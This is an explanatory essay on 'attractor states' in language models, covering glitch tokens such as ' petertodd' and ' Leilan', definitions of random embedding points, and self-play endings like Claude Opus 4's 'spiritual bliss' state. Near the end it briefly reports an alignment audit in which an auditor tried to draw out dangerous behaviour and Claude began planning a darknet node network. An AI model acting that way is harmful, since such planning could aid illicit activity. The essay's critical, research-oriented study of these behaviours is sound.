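# Attractor states in language models: finding the prompts and tokens that return the same content, and what those regions are

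## What "attractor state", "latent space" and "archetypal content" mean

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four language models for a story 20,000 times, with prompts no more specific than "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

Language models settle into repeated content of this sort in many settings, and researchers call this an attractor state, a term borrowed from the mathematics of dynamical systems. They observe only that a model repeatedly reaches a similar set of outputs from different samples, prompts or conversations. A neutral name for such a set is a stable output region. In the mathematical sense, an attractor is more than this, because states near it move toward it and return to it after a small push. Whether any stable output region of a language model behaves that way needs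 to be tested.

Archetypal content means recurrent figures, roles, settings or themes, such as the lighthouse keepers, mother goddesses and tricksters that models produce without being asked. The term describes the text and does not imply Jung's theory of archetypes, or any other theory of where the figures come from.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) puts one token at about three quarters of an English word. Lecture slides from Stanford describe generation as two steps. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, and then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats both steps. The prompt is the text a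 person supplies at the start.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The network first gives every token w a score s(w), and the formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the only two tokens are "lighthouse", with a score of 2, and "harbour", with a score of 1, then "lighthouse" has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities and raising it flattens them, but their order stays the same. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note that sharply peaked probabilities lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text. Still, a low temperature doesn't seem to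 be why language models repeat stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that changing the temperature did little to make the models' stories less alike.

Those preferences come from training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference tuning, which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Post-training often leads to mode collapse, in which the outputs narrow to a few favoured answers.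 According to Hamilton and Mimno, researchers first observed mode collapse in language models after techniques of this kind came into use.

### Attractors, basins and cycles

The mathematics starts from a map, a rule f that takes a number and returns a number. Applying the rule repeatedly, with each output as the next input, produces a sequence. The definitions here follow UMass' *Definitions about attracting and repelling* (2001), a course handout. A fixed point p is a value that the map leaves unchanged, so f(p) = p. It attracts a starting value x if the sequence that starts at x converges to p. The basin of p is the set of all starting values that p attracts, and p is an attractor if its basin includes every point within some small distance of p.

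The map that sends x to x/2 + 1 is a worked example in the University of Bristol's *Differential Equations* (2013) notes. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Starting from −2, it gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75. Both runs approach 2, which is a fixed point because 2/2 + 1 = 2. If x = 2 + d, the next value is (2 + d)/2 + 1 = 2 + d/2, so every step halves the distance to 2. The basin is therefore the whole number line. If a settled run is moved from 2 to 2.3, it returns toward 2 through 2.15 and 2.075.

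A system can repeat itself without having an attractor. If each step replaces x with 1 − x, a run that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, which looks as settled as the first example. But nudging the value from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the run alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 from then on, and it doesn't return to the old cycle. Every starting value has its own cycle except 0.5, which is a fixed point. It doesn't attract nearby values either, because 0.5 + d goes to 0.5 − d, which is just as far away. More generally, according to MathWorld's *Attractor* entry, conservative systems, which never lose their motion, have no attractors. Similarly, if two chatbots trade the same pleasantries for fifty turns, an observer has to disturb them to learn whether they return to that pattern.

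Some cycles are attractors, as the Bristol notes show with the map that sends x to (10/3)x(1 − x). Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.833, 0.463, 0.829, 0.473, and the values approach a cycle between about 0.830 and 0.470. A map can also have several attractors. Stony Brook University's *Attraction and Repulsion* notes give the example x²(3 − 2x), where starting values between 0 and 0.5 approach 0 and those between 0.5 and 1 approach 1. The two basins meet at 0.5, so a very small change to a value near 0.5 can change which attractor it approaches.

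Mathematicians have used the word "attractor" in different ways. In tracing its history, Milnor distinguishes stability, where a run that starts near a set stays near it, from attraction, where runs that start nearby eventually approach the set. A run can move far from the set before it converges, so a test for attraction in a conversation has to continue long enough to allow for that.

A language model fed its own output resembles these maps, with two complications. The first is that the map is not the model alone. Kaplanski writes the loop as a pair of steps:

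Yₜ ~ P(· | Xₜ), Xₜ₊₁ = N(Xₜ, Yₜ)

Here Xₜ is the model's input text at step t, and Yₜ is the output the model draws from its probabilities. N is the update rule, chosen by the experimenter, that builds the next input. An append rule adds the new output to the end of the old text, while a replace rule discards the old text. The same model can behave very differently under the two rules, so any attractor is a property of the model and the rule together.

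The other complication is chance, because a language model samples its output, while the maps above give the same run every time. In Kaplanski's main append set-up with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different regions about 35% of the time. This rate is the stochastic floor, and disturbed runs have to end in a different region from undisturbed ones more often than this before anyone can credit the disturbance with moving the loop.

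Kaplanski deals with both complications by replacing the mathematical definition with four pass-or-fail checks: the final region can be predicted from the state just before it; the loop stays in or returns to a region more than a chance baseline would; the pattern still appears when the measuring instrument changes; and the loop re-enters the region, contracts toward it or collapses into it. A pattern that passes three of the four counts as "attractor-like". This is a reasonable working standard, but it is looser than the one for maps, because a pattern could qualify while failing the last check, the one closest to the idea of pull.

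### Two spaces and three kinds of finding

Writers on language models use "latent space" for two different things. One is the space of the model's internal activations, which are the vectors (long lists of numbers) that each layer of its network holds for every token as it processes text. The other is the space of text embeddings. A separate encoder model reads a finished text and assigns it a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A text embedding describes only the output, so it would be the same if a person had typed the words.

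Text embeddings and a model's internal activations are easy to mix up. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports on trajectories in "latent space", meaning 384-number text embeddings from an encoder called SBERT. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) uses the same phrase for activations inside Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Kaplanski's glossary describes embedding space as something that language models work with internally, though the paper later rightly separates the density of embeddings from the model's internal probabilities. Text embeddings dominate the literature partly because companies don't release the activations of their commercial models, while anyone can embed the text that those models produce.

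"Attractor state" covers three kinds of finding. One is content that appears often in single answers, such as the lighthouse stories, which Hamilton and Mimno measured by counting words in the texts. The counts show that the model's choices are narrow. They can't show that the model is pulled toward this content, because every story began from a fresh prompt and none fed into the next, so there was no sequence of states to follow or disturb. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it calls Elara Voss, a name that several models give to characters, "attractor"-like. The same paper also applies the word to a failure in which Llama translates a passage as instructed and then cannot stop, repeating itself in exact or near cycles. This is closer to the mathematical meaning, because each token feeds back into the next. The paper suggests that such runs get caught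 in fixed regions of the model's latent space, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

A different finding is the endpoint of a long loop. The usual method is self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model that starts from a seed prompt, the opening message. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" state, in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 move from philosophy through mutual gratitude into symbols. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates and compared different models' endpoints using text embeddings of the last turns. These embeddings measure what the models wrote, not what happened inside the networks. Endpoints were comparable when they varied the assigned roles and random seeds, which is a useful check, but they did not push a settled debate off course to see whether it came back. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), which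 separates the space of texts from the space of their embeddings, reports loops that contract or wander depending on how the experimenter words the instruction.

Chytas and Singh's attractors are regions of activations at a given layer. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, a question about Gandalf and a question about Mount Doom produce nearly the same vector, though they share almost no words. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act together as a contraction toward a region for each concept. They approximate the effect with a map that sends a vector V to MV + t, where the matrix M shrinks distances. This is a many-dimensional version of x/2 + 1, with steps that represent progress through the network's layers instead of turns in a conversation. The approximation is rough because a real network passes its input through each layer only once, and each layer has its own weights. Because the prompts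 were already about Tolkien, a cluster like this can't show that a model drifts toward Tolkien when left to itself.

### Steering and its controls

Researchers can push a model toward a region by changing the prompt or by activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it generates text. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations on texts about a concept and subtract the average on texts about other things.

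Prompts and added vectors give different evidence. A prompt that mentions the sea may produce lighthouses simply because it mentions the sea. If an added vector produces lighthouses in answer to a prompt about tax law, then that direction in activation space can cause the content. But the experiment does not establish that the model's activations ever move in that direction without the added vector.

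A model may return the same content simply because of how the prompt is worded. This is a standing worry in this field, particularly with glitch tokens, which are vocabulary items that were rare or absent in training and so produce erratic output. Suppose a researcher asks for a myth about a glitch token and gets a goddess. The researcher can then try a control token, an ordinary token in the same place in the same prompt. If the model writes about a goddess again, the word "myth" is probably the cause. The same problem affects the probe prompt, a fixed question that researchers ask at the end of a run to assess the model's state. If the question is what the model feels most deeply, the answers will resemble one another to some extent whatever came before.

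### Three readings

On one reading, stable output regions are settled states of the individual model, produced by its particular training. On a second, they come from training data that many models share, so Elias the lighthouse keeper is not specific to any one model. On a third, the prompt and the analysis produce them, and a different question, update rule or clustering method would have produced different regions. These readings can be true of different cases, or each can be partly true of the same case. Kaplanski raises the same possibility for loops, where an apparent attractor may come from the model, the update rule or a combination of the two.

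Three tests help to distinguish these readings. The first is to reword the prompt. If the region disappears, that supports the third reading, and if it persists, researchers can check whether other models share it. The second is to disturb the loop. A loop that behaves like x/2 + 1 returns to the same state afterwards, while one that behaves like 1 − x merely repeats. The third is to look inside the network. If outputs cluster in the space of text embeddings but the model's activations show no matching region, the clusters may come more from the encoder than from the model.

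## Searching for tokens and prompts that return the same content

Rewording a prompt takes nothing more than access to a model, so most searches for stable output regions begin there. A researcher puts a token or a name into a prompt, samples many answers and checks whether the same content keeps coming back when the rest of the prompt changes. A careful search has six steps:

1. Choose the candidate tokens, and write the list down before reading any output.
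2. Put each candidate into several neutral sentence frames, such as "The word X refers to" or "Yesterday I read about X". Leave out words like "myth" and "archetype", which call for a particular kind of answer.
3. Sample a few hundred completions of each frame, all at the same temperature.
4. Repeat this with control tokens in the same frames. Good controls include ordinary tokens picked at random, invented names that resemble the candidate, and other rare tokens.
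5. Sort the completions into themes, preferably without knowing which token produced which completion, and score how concentrated they are.
6. Repeat the search on other models.

A percentage is more precise when it is based on more completions. If a theme appears in half of the completions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 250 completions, and about 22 points with only 20.

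### Scoring the results

A simple concentration score is the chance that two completions, drawn at random, share a theme. If pᵢ is the share of completions with theme i, the score is

C = Σ pᵢ²

It is 1 when every completion has the same theme and close to 0 when nearly all of them differ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test token produces 250 completions, of which 150 are about a goddess, 50 about a queen and 10 about each of five other themes. Then C = 0.6² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.04² = 0.408. If 20 control tokens in the same frame average 0.20, and the highest of them reaches 0.31, the test token's completions are about twice as concentrated as the control average.

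The score doesn't reflect which theme is common, so the researcher also has to compare the themes in the test and control completions. A goddess in 60% of the test completions means little if she also appears in 55% of the control completions.

Beating 20 controls is also fairly weak evidence, because a token that is no different from the controls still has a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of ranking first. Reducing that error rate to 0.1% takes 999 controls, and even 0.1% is too high for a search through a whole vocabulary.

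GPT-3, the main model in this work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If someone screens all of them with a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary tokens, they should expect about 50 false hits (50,257 × 0.001), even if no token has any special content. If ten tokens do have stable content and the test finds them all, the list will have about 60 entries, and five in six of them will be false. Testing those 60 again with fresh completions and new frames, at the same error rate, should reduce the 50 false hits to 0.05 on average. The frames have to be new because a frame that happened to produce a false hit for a token the first time will do so again.

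### The discovery of glitch tokens

The best-known search of this kind, described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), began by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins chose an output and looked for the input most likely to produce it. Researchers already did this with image classifiers, by starting from random pixels and making small changes that raised the score for a label such as "goldfish". Text is harder because tokens are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from "sea" to "harbour".

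But a language model begins by turning each token into a vector, called a token embedding, and a vector can change by small amounts. Token embeddings are part of the model, unlike text embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted these vectors step by step to make the chosen output more likely. They also kept the vectors close to those of real tokens, since most of the embedding space contains no tokens.

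The method works only if related tokens have nearby vectors. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Many of the clusters contained related words and changed little when the starting centres changed. The tokens closest to the centres, though, were strings like ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan' and 'cloneembedreportprint', which had no obvious connection to the clusters. (The opening space is part of the token.)

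Many of these strings were near the centroid, the mean of all the token embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that shares GPT-3's vocabulary, ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was 0.063 from the centroid. Watkins (2024), in *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, later gave the average distance for GPT-J tokens as 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', it answered "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each token in the vocabulary. Simple text matching ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to reproduce 374 of them. About 241 of these were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it returned as "website". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults, unrelated words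 or other glitch tokens.

The likely cause is that developers build the vocabulary from frequent strings in one collection of text, then train the network on another. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the first collection included Reddit threads, gaming logs and the back ends of shopping sites, much of which the second left out. Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token appears in the text. If a token hardly ever appears, its vector stays close to its random starting values and the later layers aren't trained to process it, so the network treats it as a more or less arbitrary mixture of features.

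This explains erratic output, but not output that keeps returning to one theme. The requests to repeat a token turned up little stable content. Rumbelow and Watkins worded the request in twelve slightly different ways, and only two tokens gave the same answer to all twelve. ' Dragonbound' produced "Deity", and the other token produced a shortened version of itself. Many glitch tokens even gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the output should never vary.

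### Detecting them since

A researcher who has a model's weights can now look for suspicious vectors first, and ask the model to repeat the corresponding tokens only to confirm them. Which vectors count as suspicious depends on the model. In GPT-2-xl, glitch tokens tend to lie as far as possible from the centroid, the opposite of what happens in GPT-J. A researcher can also make a glitch token by adding an untrained vector to an open model's vocabulary. This is a useful control because the training data can't have given that vector a meaning.

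The original tokens have mostly gone out of use. ChatGPT stopped reacting to them in February 2023, probably because OpenAI switched it to a new vocabulary, in which "petertodd" is several ordinary tokens. OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the original experiments. Even before then, davinci-instruct-beta had changed, and one token that had produced an insult every time in early 2023 did so in only about 3% of runs by the end of the year.

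New vocabularies can still bring new glitch tokens. Later posts on the forum LessWrong, following up on Rumbelow and Watkins, reported anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and in DeepSeek-V3 and r1 in January 2025. A post from September 2025 examined what can be learned about OpenAI's training data from its open-weight gpt-oss models. As of 2026, companies with leading commercial models keep their token embeddings private, so outsiders can search those models only by prompting, much as Rumbelow and Watkins did.

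### ' petertodd' in GPT-3

Watkins noticed ' petertodd' because of a single output. He had changed one of his polite requests to "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!", and davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with other glitch tokens. A token chosen because of one output is like an entry on the list of 60 in the illustration above, and only new tests can show whether the effect is real.

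Watkins (2023) ran many such tests in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*. He typically sampled 250 completions of each prompt, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and added controls with randomly selected tokens where appropriate. He used three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, davinci-instruct-beta, and the more polished assistant text-davinci-003. The ‘ petertodd’ token comes from the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but the outputs are not evidence about him.

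In davinci-instruct-beta, the theme was antagonism. Watkins asked which character from the Bible was most closely related to ' petertodd', and 112 of the 250 answers were Satan, the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist. For other stories, the most common answers were Sauron (78), Voldemort (89) and the Master, the villain of *Doctor Who* (151). Among Tarot cards, the Tower, a symbol of sudden upheaval, came up 142 times. The poems were mostly bleak or violent, and almost 20% of completions of "This is the tale of petertodd and" involved a quest to rule or destroy the world.

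Other questions gave less clear results. Among Hindu deities, Shiva (58) was only slightly ahead of Vishnu (48) and Brahma (41). The write-up gives no counts for control names in these questions. Those counts are needed because villains are among the most famous characters in many of these stories, and any unfamiliar name might produce a villain.

Watkins did give control results for another theme, artificial intelligence. The controls were "petertogg", an invented look-alike, and ' gmaxwell', a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's username. The percentages are the shares of text-davinci-003's completions that mentioned AI.

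| Prompt | ' petertodd' | petertogg | ' gmaxwell' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me something reassuring about it | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

These gaps are far too large to be sampling noise. The look-alike rules out the spelling as the cause, and ' gmaxwell' makes the Bitcoin connection an unlikely cause. The controls also answer the objection that the last prompt, like any question about steering civilisation, invites an answer about AI. This is the study's best evidence that a token can bring its own content with it, though it rests on two controls and one version of GPT-3.

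The antagonism did not carry over to text-davinci-003, where the character most closely related to ' petertodd' was the priest Melchizedek in the Bible and the android Data in *Star Trek*. When Watkins had the models complete a sentence about the archetype that ' petertodd' represents, at temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta gave the anti-hero and text-davinci-003 gave the hero. He attributes the reversal to post-training, which would mean that pretraining alone doesn't determine what a token returns.

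### From ' petertodd' to ' Leilan'

When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about ' petertodd', it usually wrote about something else. In 2,000 runs of a single prompt, 1,042 poems (52%) mentioned ' Leilan', 488 mentioned ' Pyrrha', 485 mentioned ' Skydragon' and only 12 (0.6%) mentioned ' petertodd'. All four names are glitch tokens, which tend to cluster together in GPT-J's embedding space. If the same is true of GPT-3, the network may not distinguish them reliably. This would explain why one replaces another, but not why ' Leilan' appeared most often.

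The favourite depended on the wording. Watkins later combined 96 ways of making the request with 48 kinds of text, 4,608 prompts in all, and recorded the probabilities of the next token. ' Skydragon' averaged 22.2% and ' Leilan' 21.7%, so the two-to-one lead from the single prompt had disappeared. A request for a beautiful psalm typically led to ' Leilan', and one that mentioned evil plans for world domination led to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics. Still, the same few names appeared across thousands of prompts, which is hard to explain by wording.

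Leilan is a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game whose log files ended up in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. Watkins ran the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times on each version of GPT-3 to find out what it associated with her. The table gives the share of completions that mention each theme.

| Theme | davinci | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
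|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| Motherhood | 32% | 58% | 66% |
| Fertility | 8% | 16% | 87% |
| Mesopotamia | 6% | 1% | 87% |
| War | 15% | 6% | 26% |
| Love | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| Moon | 3% | 10% | 8% |

The goddess is the most common theme in all three. But great mothers, heroes and tricksters are the standard examples of archetypes, so a prompt containing "archetype of" might well produce a mother goddess for an unfamiliar name that sounds female. The write-up gives no comparable percentages for control tokens, so we can't tell how much of the 93% is due to the token ' Leilan' rather than the prompt.

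Watkins also asked for poems about Leilan without using the word "archetype", and both instruction-tuned versions portrayed her as a goddess of the moon, beauty and love. They therefore don't need that word to portray her as a goddess, but it does seem to affect her attributes, since the moon is prominent in the poems and appears in only 3% to 10% of the completions about archetypes.

### What the training text about Leilan explains

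The sources also give some reason to expect a goddess, or something close to one. The game presents Leilan as a dragon or god in the form of a winged woman with flaming swords. Watkins found two pieces of fan fiction about her from 2015, in which she fights Satan alongside other characters from the game. If GPT-3 was trained on them, they could account for the war theme and for the completions in which ' Leilan' stands for light against darkness. They might also help explain the stories in which she and ' petertodd' are opposing deities, since ' petertodd' often became Satan.

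The game connects her with fire, so they don't explain the moon or motherhood. Watkins suggests that those associations come from Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria. Texts about the site would put the token near the names of Mesopotamian goddesses such as Ishtar. This fits text-davinci-003, where 87% of completions mention Mesopotamia, much better than the other two versions, where 1% and 6% do. These explanations are inferences from what was online, since OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data.

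### The repeat on GPT-2 and GPT-J

After OpenAI retired GPT-3, *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* repeated part of the work on GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2, which are open models with the same vocabulary as GPT-3. Each model completed three prompts 250 times at a temperature of 1. One prompt began "The archetypes ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' represent, respectively", and the other two covered one name each. In the results, ' Leilan' appears as feminine, nurturing and divine, and ' petertodd' as masculine, worldly and powerful.

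The wording explains much of this. The prompts state that both names are archetypes, and "respectively" calls for a pair of contrasting answers, such as the obvious masculine and feminine or sun and moon. The set-up lists no control tokens, so it can't show whether two arbitrary names, one of them containing "peter", would have produced the same contrast.

The scoring is also a problem because three chatbots, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, summarised the themes of the completions, and nobody counted how often each theme occurred. The summaries also disagree. Claude Opus's summary for the smaller GPT-2 described ' petertodd' as the ruler and ' Leilan' as the supporter. Claude Sonnet's described ' Leilan' as the established authority and ' petertodd' as the innovator who disrupts it. According to Claude Sonnet's summary, GPT-J did not portray either name in a completely stable way.

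A fourth kind of prompt avoided the word "archetype" and began a list of English words associated with each name. Each model completed it 150 times. These lists contained more of the dark and hostile associations that GPT-3 had shown for ' petertodd', along with words clearly linked to the Bitcoin developer. In a separate test on GPT-2, the experimenter searched for prompts that made ' petertodd' the most likely next token. The continuations discussed blockchains and proof of work, or gave the address of the developer's website. Both results show that the smaller models had learned something about who ' petertodd' was.

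This weakens the idea that the token has no meaning of its own and the model projects an archetype onto it. The hostile words also appeared with a plainer prompt and in more than one model, which is evidence that the prompts about archetypes did not create the hostile theme. The theme may come from heated arguments about Bitcoin, but nobody has traced it to particular texts.

### Definitions of points that are not tokens

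For *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Watkins next replaced real tokens with arbitrary points in GPT-J's embedding space. He inserted each point into a prompt as if it were a token and had the model complete a sentence giving its typical definition. The definitions depended on the point's distance from the centroid, and the same few odd subjects kept coming up, such as holes and people who don't belong to some group. *Mapping the semantic void II* tracked the definitions along lines between pairs of tokens, and *Mapping the semantic void III* measured how quickly a definition decays as random displacements move the point further from its starting position. As with the lighthouse stories, each definition comes from a fresh prompt, so these displacements can't test for an attractor.

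In *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, Watkins extended the experiment to sixteen base models, with 50 random points at each of about 15 distances. He found what he called "weirdly specific universalities". Membership or non-membership of a group was by far the most common theme. Eight models defined at least one point with the exact words "not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Ten defined at least one as a person who was not a member of the Church of England, and nine as a person who was not a member of the clergy. Small round objects, holes, and pieces of "wood or metal" also recurred.

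Some readers suspected a side effect of layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network and might behave strangely with points so far from any real token. Watkins responded with evidence that unusual vectors can't be the whole explanation. He asked models to define an empty pair of quotation marks, using a prompt that contains only ordinary tokens. Two of the Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI, again defined it as someone outside the Latter-day Saints' church. The base version of GPT-4 defined it as a person who is not a member of the clergy under eleven differently worded prompts at temperature 0.

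Small changes to these prompts also changed the output substantially. GPT-4 defined the empty string as a person outside the clergy when the prompt used "According to the dictionary", and as "to make a hole in something" when it used "According to my dictionary". When Watkins supplied the definition as far as the word "Church", more than 30% of GPT-4's completions named the Latter-day Saints and nearly all the rest named the Church of England. No completions named the Latter-day Saints when the prompt used single quotation marks instead of double ones.

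A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* blamed the low temperature. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, which isn't the same as picking the most likely definition. If each of twelve successive words has a 60% chance given the words before it, the model produces the whole phrase every time at temperature 0, but only about 0.2% of the time at temperature 1. "A person who is not a member of the" is vague enough to fit almost anything, and "Church of" is one of its most common continuations. This also helps explain why the models named communist parties far more often than Democrats or Republicans, which puzzled Watkins. The choice depends on how often a group's name follows "member of the", and "member of the Communist Party" is a set phrase from the McCarthy era.

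Temperature can't fully explain the themes, because some of them also appeared in GPT-4 at temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5. Another commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* guessed that the membership theme came from database queries, in which an empty string can stand for all elements or none, but had no explanation for the small round things.

The search also left plenty of room for chance. It produced about 12,000 definitions (50 points at 15 distances in 16 models), and Watkins picked out the themes after reading them. A commenter on *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology*, a related post about one region of that model's embedding space, objected that there was "a huge amount of room" to find whatever patterns were most eye-catching. The objection is weaker for an exact sixteen-word phrase that turns up in eight models, although those models aren't independent,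 since three are sizes of Pythia and two are sizes of GPT-2. The repetition across families is evidence that these definitions aren't specific to one model. It doesn't show whether they come from shared training data or from the shared wording of the prompt, because every model had to complete a definition.

### A base model with almost no prompt

One way to test how a prompt's framing affects the output is to remove it. In a small pilot test, an experimenter gave the base version of Llama 3 8B an empty prompt or a single token, then fed its output back in as the next input. Over about 20 runs per condition, the model produced no structured output and mostly repeated the token. When the experimenter added the line "You are a helpful assistant", the loops produced sustained role-based language, starting with repetitions of that line. A longer prompt led to circular statements about poems.

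The contrast with the definition prompts suggests that a base model needs some kind of frame before it settles on anything recognisable. The evidence is weak, though, because the test covered one model and text from the command-line program had contaminated some of the baseline runs. The scoring also used fixed text patterns to detect phrases such as "I am an assistant", statements of goals, numbered lists and computer code, so it would mostly have missed a loop that kept returning to a goddess or a lighthouse keeper.

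## The view that each model has its own settled states

Assistant models behave very differently from the bare Llama base model when they run in a loop. They produce long, structured conversations, and copies of the same model often finish in much the same way. On one view, this is because each model has its own settled states. The best evidence for this view comes from self-play, where the experimenter supplies only the seed prompt and usually a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). In an ordinary chat, the user keeps adding new material, so it's hard to tell whether the user or the model determines where the conversation goes.

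If the view is right, one model should reach similar endings from different seed prompts, and different models should reach different endings from the same seed prompt. A model should also keep some of its habits when it talks to a different model.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The finding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports on the company's pre-release testing. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". The card gives word and emoji counts for 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

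In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely and write in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or near-empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic gives the 90–100% figure only for the discussion of consciousness, and says no more precisely than "most" how many conversations reached the later themes.

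| Word | Average uses per conversation | Share of conversations | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| perfect | 45.1 | 100% | 188 |
| recognition | 38.3 | 99.5% | 133 |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% | 267 |

The word "eternal" appeared in 199 of the 200 conversations, which is striking. But the counts would be more informative alongside counts from another model, because the full list also includes "every", "always", "never" and "feel", which would appear in a long conversation on almost any subject.

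The emoji varied much more than the words. The most common one, a swirling star, appeared in 65.5% of the conversations, folded hands in 42.5% and the Om symbol in 32%. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, but it averaged 15 uses across all 200 conversations because a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals. The copies therefore end on a shared theme, but not on the same text.

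Anthropic also saw the blissful state in automated alignment tests, which gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Claude entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude started by planning a network of darknet nodes and ended with the characters for "one", "nothingness" and "emptiness" and a title of the Buddha.

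Although 13% is much less than "most", it is better evidence of a pull, because these conversations started on subjects far from spirituality. The evidence would be weaker if the auditors were also Claude models, since the conversations would then be closer to self-play than they look. Anthropic did use a Claude-based auditor in another test in the same system card. Kyle Fish said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the state appeared across several experiments and even after adversarial openings. This supports the finding's consistency, but Fish ran the experiments, so his account is not an independent replication.

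Anthropic says the state emerged without intentional training for it. But the company did train Claude to have selected character traits, and a warm, curious character might be enough to start such a conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the loop amplifies a slight bias toward these subjects.

The ending also depends on the rules of the conversation. When Anthropic let the copies stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically finished before any spiritual phase. Claude therefore typically goes through the full sequence only when it can't leave the conversation. This is an example of Kaplanski's point that a loop's behaviour comes from the model and the update rule together.

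The copies also do not express a consistent view of themselves. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Opus 4 as part of the same assessment, found that simple changes in prompting could make it claim to be a person or largely dismiss the idea of its own welfare. Opus 4 seems to return to the subject more consistently than it reaches any particular conclusion about it.

### The same test on other models

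Showing that each model has its own ending requires comparing several models, so Aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026), in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, ran self-play on a range of models from different companies. Each conversation lasted 30 turns, used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and started from one of five open-ended seed prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Each model's endings were roughly consistent across the five prompts, but endings differed a good deal between models.

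| Model | Typical ending |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Systems, protocols and templates, revised in numbered versions |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | Escalating strings of invented, cosmic-sounding words |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Self-examination, then goodbyes and silence |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI) | No single ending; some long farewells |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 drafted a "Growth Contract" together. By version 3.1, each was asking the other for details of its job, though neither had one. One eventually answered "engineering", and they continued drafting.

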